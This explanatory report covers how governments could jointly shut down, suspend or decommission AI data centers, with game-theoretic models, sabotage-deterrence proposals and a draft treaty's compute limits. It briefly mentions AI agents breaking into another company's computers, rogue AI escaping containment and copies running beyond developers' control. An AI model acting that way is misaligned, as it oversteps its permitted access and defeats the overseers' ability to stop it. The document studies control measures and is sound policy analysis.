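# International cooperation to shut down or control AI data centers

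## What it takes to switch off an AI system that runs in several countries

Companies train and run advanced AI systems in data centers, and one system often runs in several countries at once. Its developer may be based in one country, the owner of the machines in another, and its users in dozens more. No single government has authority over all of them. Whether governments could act together to stop such a system became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

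### Data centers, chips and weights

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counts neighboring buildings (as a rule of thumb, those less than 10 kilometers apart) as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The computers rely on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialized for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

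Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts compare facilities in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip performs per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

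To train a model, thousands of chips work together for weeks, adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. The resulting file of numbers is called the model weights. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion floating-point operations (FLOP), on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips. Running a model, or inference, means loading the weights onto chips and using them to answer requests, which takes far less hardware. For example, the weights of Llama 3.3 70B fill 140 gigabytes and run on two H100s, according to sgopaluni's newsletter post *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*. The leading models are larger, and a company with millions of users runs many copies, but one copy needs only a tiny fraction of the hardware that trained the model.

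To prevent training, a government has to stop a fairly small number of very large sites, but stopping a finished model means dealing with every place that has the file and enough chips to run it.

### The parties that can stop a hosted system

The developer is the obvious party to contact because it can withdraw its service in every country at once, by cancelling users' access and halting the servers it controls. But developers mostly rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of those they use. Some copies of their models also run outside their control. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue from those copies but has no operational control over the machines that run them. Counting this computing would raise OpenAI's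 total by around 25%, and perhaps by as much as 50%.

When copies of an AI system run on chips rented from a cloud provider, somebody has to contact that provider to shut them down. The provider can suspend a customer's account and remotely power down machines in every country where it operates. But it controls only its own machines, and a large developer uses several providers. OpenAI, for example, has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google.

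The facility's owner may be yet another company, or a joint venture with outside investors. It can cut the building's power and network connections, but this stops every tenant's systems, including those that pose no danger. The owner can also be a competitor of the tenant. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with around 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

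A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid, but this may not shut it down, because many sites do not depend on the grid alone. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, and the plans for one of the data centers Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators, as Epoch AI notes. US air-pollution rules may restrict the diesel generators at a gigawatt-scale site to a few hours of operation before its owner needs a major permit, but this legal limit would not physically stop them from running longer.

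The host state, the country where the data center stands, can give orders to everyone on the site or send people to disconnect it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the journalist Peter Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation on shutting down a single location: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer calls doing it on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do."

The state where the developer is based has no police in the host state, but if its laws allow it, it can compel the developer or the cloud provider to shut down machines abroad through the company's own remote controls. A state that controls the supply of chips can also apply pressure, though more slowly. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 16, 2026, under which nobody may ship chips without a US license to a foreign data center that lets Chinese companies use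 more computing than about 760 H100s provide. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licenses or face future export restrictions. A threat to withhold the next shipment may persuade an operator to cut off a customer, but it does not turn off chips the operator already has.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived. This would be a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of the chip that limits its use, and whoever sent the message could stop chips in any country by withholding it. The Indian Express (2026) reports that such a redesign could take years and that hackers who captured a kill switch could use it themselves.

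### One model, five countries

Suppose a company in country A develops a model, and a cloud company, also from A, hosts it in data centers in B and C. People in D use it over the internet. Someone in E runs a copy of the weights on local machines. That copy may have been licensed, published by the developer, or stolen. Each government then orders the system shut down.

| Order from | What stops | What keeps running |
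|---|---|---|
| A (developer and cloud company) | The machines in B and C, and with them the service in D, if the companies comply | The copy in E |
| B (host) | The machines in B | The machines in C, which can take over B's traffic; the copy in E |
| C (host) | The machines in C | The machines in B, which can take over C's traffic; the copy in E |
| D (users) | Ordinary access from D | All the machines in B, C and E |
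| E (holder of a copy) | The copy in E | All the machines in B and C |

A's order has the largest effect and requires no action by foreign officials. It assumes that the companies still control their machines and that B and C do not forbid local staff to carry out a foreign order. B can be more certain of its result because it can physically unplug the hardware, but the effect may be small. If C has spare chips, the cloud company can move B's work there, and users will hardly notice because distance adds so little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a model needs about ten seconds to write a typical long answer, while a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo.

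D is in the worst position. If the system is attacking a hospital in D, blocking D's own users doesn't affect the attacking machines, and a filter on incoming traffic works only if it can identify the attack traffic. D must ask for help from either A or both B and C. Only E has lawful authority over the copy in E.

The governments of A and E can therefore stop every running copy together, and so can those of B, C and E. The first combination is better because, if B and C unplug their machines and A does nothing, the developer still has the weights and can start again in a sixth country. Both combinations also depend on everyone knowing about the copy in E. Vermeer makes the same point about the technical tools for isolating a system, which work only if defenders know where it is running.

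### Where the computing is, and who owns it

How many governments matter depends on where the chips are. The customs-based estimate of October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters, as of May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The American share of new supply seems to be rising. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the same Epoch research.

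Figures for AI computing in China are less reliable than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information is scarce. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, the best public list of individual sites, covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a range from 30% to 79%. Whether inspectors could find the rest is a question for verification research.

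Electricity helps explain the concentration. Epoch AI expected AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation and 2.5% of Chinese, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's. Smaller countries can still host very large data centers. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, at 473 megawatts, is the fifth largest by power among the sites Epoch knows of.

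The location of an AI supercomputer does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. Rented foreign computing made up about a fifth of China's supply as of November 2026, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but its count excludes computing rented abroad and smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

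To enforce a shutdown, Malaysian officials can enter a data center in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company, and the United States can threaten its chip supply. Neither government can do much about Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is in China and has a Chinese owner and Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

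Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. All five are American, so a US president who wanted to stop most of the world's AI computing would have few companies to deal with.

The operators are private companies, which changes what one government can promise another. A government can order its own staff to shut down a military installation, but it has to compel or persuade companies that lose money for every hour a system is off. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned to use" it. The same hardware also runs other services. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories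 inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for tasks such as recommending videos and placing advertisements, often inside the same companies. Closing a data center to stop one model may therefore also stop many services that nobody considers dangerous.

### Three aims under one name

People who call for "shutting down AI" can mean three things, and they differ in how much foreign help they need and how soon.

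An emergency shutdown stops a particular AI system within minutes to days because it is causing or threatening harm. The press calls the mechanism a "kill switch." If the developer and its cloud providers control every copy, they don't need to involve a foreign government, and they can act within minutes if they have decided beforehand who gives the order. Once a copy is running beyond their control, as in country E, the shutdown requires E's help the same day. Officials in A then have to know already whom to call in E, and that person has to act on incomplete information from a foreign government.

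A suspension is a temporary halt to a class of activity, such as all training runs above a certain size. Taking days or weeks to prepare one does little harm. A government can suspend training on its own territory without asking anyone, and a suspension by the United States alone would halt a large part of the world's training. But developers elsewhere could carry on and catch up, so the foreign help that matters is a matching suspension by the rival country. For training, the main rivals are the United States and China, which account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's analysis of Epoch's database of notable models. A suspension of running models would have to include many more countries, because running a model takes so little computing. In either case the chips remain installed, so each side has to keep checking that the other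 has not switched them back on.

Decommissioning takes the hardware permanently out of use by dismantling, destroying or removing it. This would be too slow for an emergency. Crews would need months or years to work through millions of chips, each host state would have to let them in, and the owners would presumably want compensation. Construction and computing equipment for Stargate Abilene alone cost an estimated $32 billion. Decommissioning also does not destroy the system's weights, which fit on ordinary storage drives. It would have to include chip factories as well, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that rate held, chipmakers would sell about one and a half times as much computing power in the year after the dismantling as in all the years before it.

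## Strategic theory: when rival states would agree to stop

A government that suspends AI training at home gains little safety if its main rival continues. Each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, can show when both governments would stop and when each would keep training regardless of what the other did.

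### An illustrative model of two governments

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. Two rival governments each decide whether to stop their most advanced AI work or keep it running. If both stop, each scores 0.

A government that keeps running its AI data centers after its rival stops gains G, the value of a lead. Running them also creates a probability p of a disaster, such as a rogue AI that nobody can contain, in which every country loses L. The expected value of running alone is therefore G − pL, so a government whose rival has stopped does best to stop too only if pL exceeds G. If G = 10 and L = 100, p must exceed 10%.

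Inspections lower that threshold. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a government that secretly runs, and the penalty is 10. Cheating then carries an expected penalty of 5, which cuts the gain from 10 to 5, so stopping is the best reply once p exceeds 5%.

If the rival keeps running, the government faces the risk p whether it runs or stops, so the size of p doesn't affect its choice. If it stops, it also falls behind, a disadvantage D of 15. If it runs, it avoids falling behind but adds 10 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 10. Running is the best reply because 10 is less than 15.

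With p = 12% and no inspections, one government's average scores are:

| Its choice | If the rival stops | If the rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −27 (disadvantage 15, risk 12) |
| Run | −2 (gain 10, risk 12) | −22 (risk 12 + 10) |

If both governments stop, or both run, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. Both governments much prefer stopping together. But a government that stops while its rival runs does 5 points worse than if it had also run, while one that stops along with its rival does only 2 points better than if it had cheated. It should therefore stop only if it is more than 71% (5/7) sure that its rival will. Inspections reduce the required confidence to 42% because they lower the payoff from running alone from −2 to −7.

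At p = 8%, without inspections, running alone is worth +2. Each government then runs no matter what it expects the other to do, and both end up with −18. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. Trust doesn't solve it, because a government would still run even if it were certain that its rival would stop. The inspections would help by reducing the value of running alone from +2 to −3.

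An emergency shutdown is usually an easier case. A rogue AI that is already doing damage offers its host little gain, and every copy left running may add far more than 10 points to the risk. If a government's own copies add more than 15 points, it does best to stop them even if its rival does nothing. Suspensions are the main difficulty, because they require governments to give up systems that still seem useful and under control.

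### A published model with two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, presents a similar model. Two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

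A country that accelerates against a slower rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Using invented numbers again, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, accelerating gains 0.25 × 80 = 20. The countries then face a prisoner's dilemma if c is 15 but can sustain restraint if c is 25.

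In a second version, the countries each choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country gets returns from ordinary AI progress. If acceleration has a net advantage when AGI arrives, restraint must bring higher returns before then. With a net advantage of 5, those returns must be 0.56 higher per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, 5 higher if the chance is 50%, and 20 higher if it is 80%. So governments would find restraint easiest to sustain while AGI seems far off, when they also have the least reason to practice it.

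When countries can react to each other, each can also promise to keep to the slower pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the deal. Abraham and colleagues point out that such threats work only if a country can tell that its rival has cheated.

Their model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so countries can choose to go fast or slow but cannot all stop. It also assumes that one reckless developer is enough to impose the whole cost c. A country whose rival accelerates therefore always does best to accelerate too. In the illustrative model, such a country would do better to stop if its own work added more than 15 points of risk.

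Neither model establishes the real values of its parameters. Nobody has measured p, yet in the illustrative model a change from 9% to 11% turns a prisoner's dilemma into a problem that trust can solve. Both models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although private companies own most of the machines, and both treat the two countries as identical. Panelists in a discussion summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against seeing US-Chinese competition as a simple or symmetric race. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may concentrate on building the most advanced models and China on spreading their use. If so, a suspension of frontier training that left existing models running would set China back less than the United States.

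### Obstacles to an agreement

Governments may disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose one believes p is 12% and the other believes it is 6%. The second expects a net gain of 4 from running alone, so it will run. The first can work this out and will run as well, even though it thinks the risk is high enough to justify a joint stop. The lower estimate therefore decides the outcome. The first government could present evidence of the danger, but the second has reason to distrust it, since any country would benefit from frightening its rival into stopping. Sharing an assessment matters more here than getting it right, because two governments that both overestimated the danger could still agree to stop.

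In the model, D represents the fear of falling behind, and analysts disagree widely about its size. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect it to be enormous. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks) could invent new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They think it might even escape nuclear deterrence and dominate its rivals completely.

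In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. He notes that North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. A perfect missile defense would be even harder to achieve, and it wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port. Even a country that AGI had made much richer could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

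Fearon seems to have the stronger argument on invasion, though it limits the disadvantage, D, without removing it. He accepts that AGI could help a country seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a defender may need time to adapt. If the true value of D were 8 instead of 15, a government in the illustrative model would do best to stop even while its rival ran, because it would lose 8 by stopping and 10 by running.

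Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the true figure. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, observes that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike is not technically feasible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favored a more aggressive US response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

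Doubt about compliance can defeat an agreement even when both sides have the same estimate of the danger. At p = 12%, without inspections, a government that is 60% sure its rival will comply should refuse to stop. Inspections are harder to arrange for AI than for missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Kreps and colleagues collection that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognizable. These standards would help if the danger came from military AI, but they would not flag a civilian model that escaped control.

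In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is more hopeful about inspecting hardware, because advanced AI needs huge, visible data centers and chips from very few suppliers. He adds that inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. The share of cheats inspectors would catch is an engineering question, and the model's 50% is only a placeholder.

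Host states outside the main rivalry can gain by staying out of an agreement. Suppose ten of them each gain 3 by serving customers whom the two large powers have turned away, and each adds 1 to the expected loss of all ten. A host would give up 3 by closing its data centers and reduce its own expected loss by only 1, so it stays open. If all ten stay open, each gains 3 but has an expected loss of 10.

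A payment or penalty of more than 2 would persuade each host to join, and a threat to its supply of American chips could serve as the penalty. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts a harsher proposal, under which signatories would be willing to bomb a data center in a country outside their agreement.

Economic costs make stopping less attractive even when everyone complies. The illustrative model has so far left these costs out. If a joint stop costs each government 5 in idle machines and lost services, stopping is better than running alone only when p exceeds 15%, so the agreement collapses at 12%. Inspections would bring the threshold back to 10%.

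Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Governments wouldn't have to give up all of this, because much of the value would come from existing AI models. A ban on the largest training runs would cost much less than closing whole data centers. Decommissioning would cost more than either, but in the model it has the advantage that a government can't secretly switch dismantled chips back on.

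### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, whose essay is also in the Kreps and colleagues collection, doubts that slowing down would make countries safer. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when rivals know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close the other side is, and may assume the worst and strike. She compares this with the early nuclear era, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster progress would shorten this period if each side could see roughly what the other was doing. AGI might then help by forecasting how a rival would react to a threat or a blockade.

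Kreps argues that a suspension would prolong the most dangerous phase, while Brundage thinks the danger is the speed of the race. He argues that companies cut back on testing to release models sooner. By 2025, the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Governments under the same pressure could lose control of an AI system, or let automated weapons escalate a clash before anyone could intervene. Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A long pause looks more dangerous on Kreps's timetable, because it would prolong decades of suspicion, and more useful on Brundage's, because safety researchers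 would otherwise have only two years left.

Kreps answers the charge that speed causes accidents by proposing to combine speed with openness, including hardware audits, tracking of computing power and monitoring of electricity use. Inspectors would need the same tools to check a suspension. Her objection therefore applies most strongly to a stop that nobody monitors. A monitored stop would reduce the uncertainty she worries about, and it wouldn't require rivals to open their programs while they are racing.

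### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states could restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country aggressively pursued AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, escalate as far as missile strikes on data centers. No country would try because each would expect this response. The proposal also calls for talks about which activities would provoke an attack, and for ways for rivals to check on one another.

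The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts this logic, because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They say MAIM only has to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a more stable system.

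The critics also doubt that a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attacker could target several weaker points. The largest data centers produce too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These are reasons to think that sabotage could delay a project, but not that it could stop a country that has stored chips and copied its model weights.

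Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival destroy it. The illustrative model supports this. At p = 8%, running alone is worth 2. If sabotage has a 50% chance of ending the project early and does no other damage, running is still worth 1 on average, which is better than stopping. The threat deters only if a successful attack inflicts more than 2 in additional damage, and a larger attack is more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to deter. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

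Any such threat requires each side to know how far the other has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why this is difficult. Spies can count chips and photograph data centers, but they may miss better algorithms, which also drive progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, having spent far less than American developers spent on comparable systems. American analysts could also overestimate China's progress if they saw it stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and concluded that it was close to superintelligence. A government that feared being attacked because of such a mistake might attack first.

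Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They would tie the main threat to a specific activity, a large fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without human involvement. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. US generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

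Other critics question whether one country could get far enough ahead to justify an attack. Wildeford is skeptical of the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney point to a gap of only months between American and Chinese capabilities. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems that can do research on their own could widen a small gap very quickly.

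Hendrycks and Khoja are right that bad intelligence is dangerous in any race, but a policy of preventive attack makes each error more harmful, and they offer no evidence that talks and inspections would reduce errors fast enough to offset that harm. They argue more convincingly that a country is unlikely to accept a voluntary halt if nobody can detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage, they say, could push a reluctant government to accept inspections, which would gradually replace spying. This is a plausible way to reach an agreement, though a country that expects an attack could just as well hide its data centers as open them to inspectors.

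### Resilience and "AGI Rideout"

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side expects to gain much from an attack. They model the strategy on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Its purpose is to avoid a strategic disaster whichever course the technology takes, and it doesn't depend on stopping anyone. They say explicitly that it aims neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace.

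Mazarr makes a similar proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI development, and protect power grids, computer networks and other services against AI-related harm. He proposes this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one country can seize control. He thinks the main danger is a growing series of separate incidents, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a system that causes harm by itself.

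In 2025, before Rideout appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja made an argument that applies to both strategies, which is that a secretive and heavily protected race would cause panic. They would treat a rival's decision to harden its projects and refuse to negotiate as evidence of hostile intentions. Mazarr answers that protection makes a first strike less tempting, as it did for nuclear forces, and that promises of restraint would reassure the other side. But if capabilities arrived so quickly that one country could pull far ahead within weeks, neither protection nor promises would reassure its rival much.

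On Brundage's account of corner-cutting, a strategy that does not slow AI development leaves developers with the same reasons to skimp on safety. Resilience can limit the damage from an accident but does little to make one less likely.

Resilience could make a stop more or less likely. If Frelinger and Mueller's defenses reduced the disadvantage of being behind from 15 to 8, then at p = 12% each government in the illustrative model would do best to stop, whether or not its rival did. But if the defenses also reduced the loss from a disaster from 100 to 60, governments would have less to fear from an accident and so less reason to stop, and running alone would again bring a net gain, of 10 − 7.2 = 2.8.

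One protection on Mazarr's list, hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, would make an agreement harder to verify. If it cut the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat from 50% to 10%, the expected penalty would fall from 5 to 1, and at p = 8% a state would expect to gain by cheating. Stronger walls and backup power at a declared facility don't have this effect. A government that wanted both protection and the option of a verified suspension could harden its data centers where they stand instead of hiding them.

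## Treaty designs: how an agreement would gather, switch off and dismantle AI hardware

Two governments that wanted to halt AI development together would still have to agree on which activities must stop, who checks, and what happens to a country that refuses. Several groups have drafted treaties that cover these points. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI wrote the most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They want to keep anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

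The proposed agreement is mainly a suspension. It would halt large training runs and some kinds of research, but companies could keep running their existing models. A country would have to dismantle its hardware only in certain circumstances, such as if it left the agreement.

### Two governments in charge

Any state could join the coalition, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so either could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, and each Council member could veto its decisions. The body's director-general could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

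Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much power because those countries lead AI development. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. The next country might need a couple of years to catch up if only the United States and China stopped.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its international agency answers to a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by a conference of all the parties. The council decides most questions by majority vote.

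Under the later draft, a company in a country like France would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in its data center before training a medium-sized model. Under the earlier draft, it could go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days. The later draft would also let the United States and China amend the agreement without a vote by the other parties. Its terms would make the coalition quick to manage but less attractive to join.

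The consensus rule also causes trouble between the two leading powers. If the United States suspected that China was hiding a data center, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice. But the whole Council has to approve the visit, so China could block it. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the 15 members could order it. Scher and colleagues expect each government to rely heavily on its own intelligence services and on inspectors stationed at declared facilities, but those inspectors would be little help in finding an undeclared one.

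Taiwan needs an arrangement of its own, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its political status is disputed. The drafters point out that although Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

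### The limits on training

Article IV would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations). A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and training data, wait for the inspectors' approval and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the agreement and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

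These limits are far below current practice. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 500 times the limit. The drafters would prefer to restrict what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low limit because they don't know how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms improve every year and get more out of the same computing.

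### Gathering the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Article V calls these covered chip clusters. Each government would give the technical body a register of their locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

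Most of the largest data centers would stay where they are, under the same owners. Scher and colleagues propose converting sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, as long as inspectors could secure them. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The US government could seize chips under its power to take private property for public use, but it would have to compensate the owners.

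The 120-day deadline looks optimistic for the smaller clusters. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centers are, and the drafters think governments could locate these within days or weeks. But chips from small sites would have to be moved to sites with enough power to run them. Moving a million chips would require about another gigawatt at the receiving sites, based on Epoch AI's figure of roughly 1,000 watts per chip. The drafters acknowledge that some countries might have to build more capacity first. They also describe a gradual version, which would give governments 10 days to bring in sites above 100,000 chips, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and further time for smaller ones.

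### Why the limit is 16 chips

A limit on training works only if nobody can exceed it on hardware that inspectors don't watch. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it achieves about 40% of that in real training, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and 16 of them do 6.4 × 10^15. At that rate, 16 H100s would take 156 million seconds, or about five years, to reach a limit of 10^24 operations. The table gives the times for larger clusters and the other limits.

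| H100s | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | 10^23 FLOP (limit for older models) | 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

Someone with 16 chips could therefore reach the level at which monitoring begins, but would take a very long time to train a prohibited new model. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 50% efficiency and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. On those assumptions, 16 chips would need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24.

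The limit is much less effective against changes to older models. An owner of 16 chips could use up the 10^23 allowance in six months, or about ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions, and then exceed it without using a declared facility. Owners could also pool their hardware. A hundred owners with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if their machines worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The agreement forbids this because it counts chips that work on a task together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to notice that the chips were working together.

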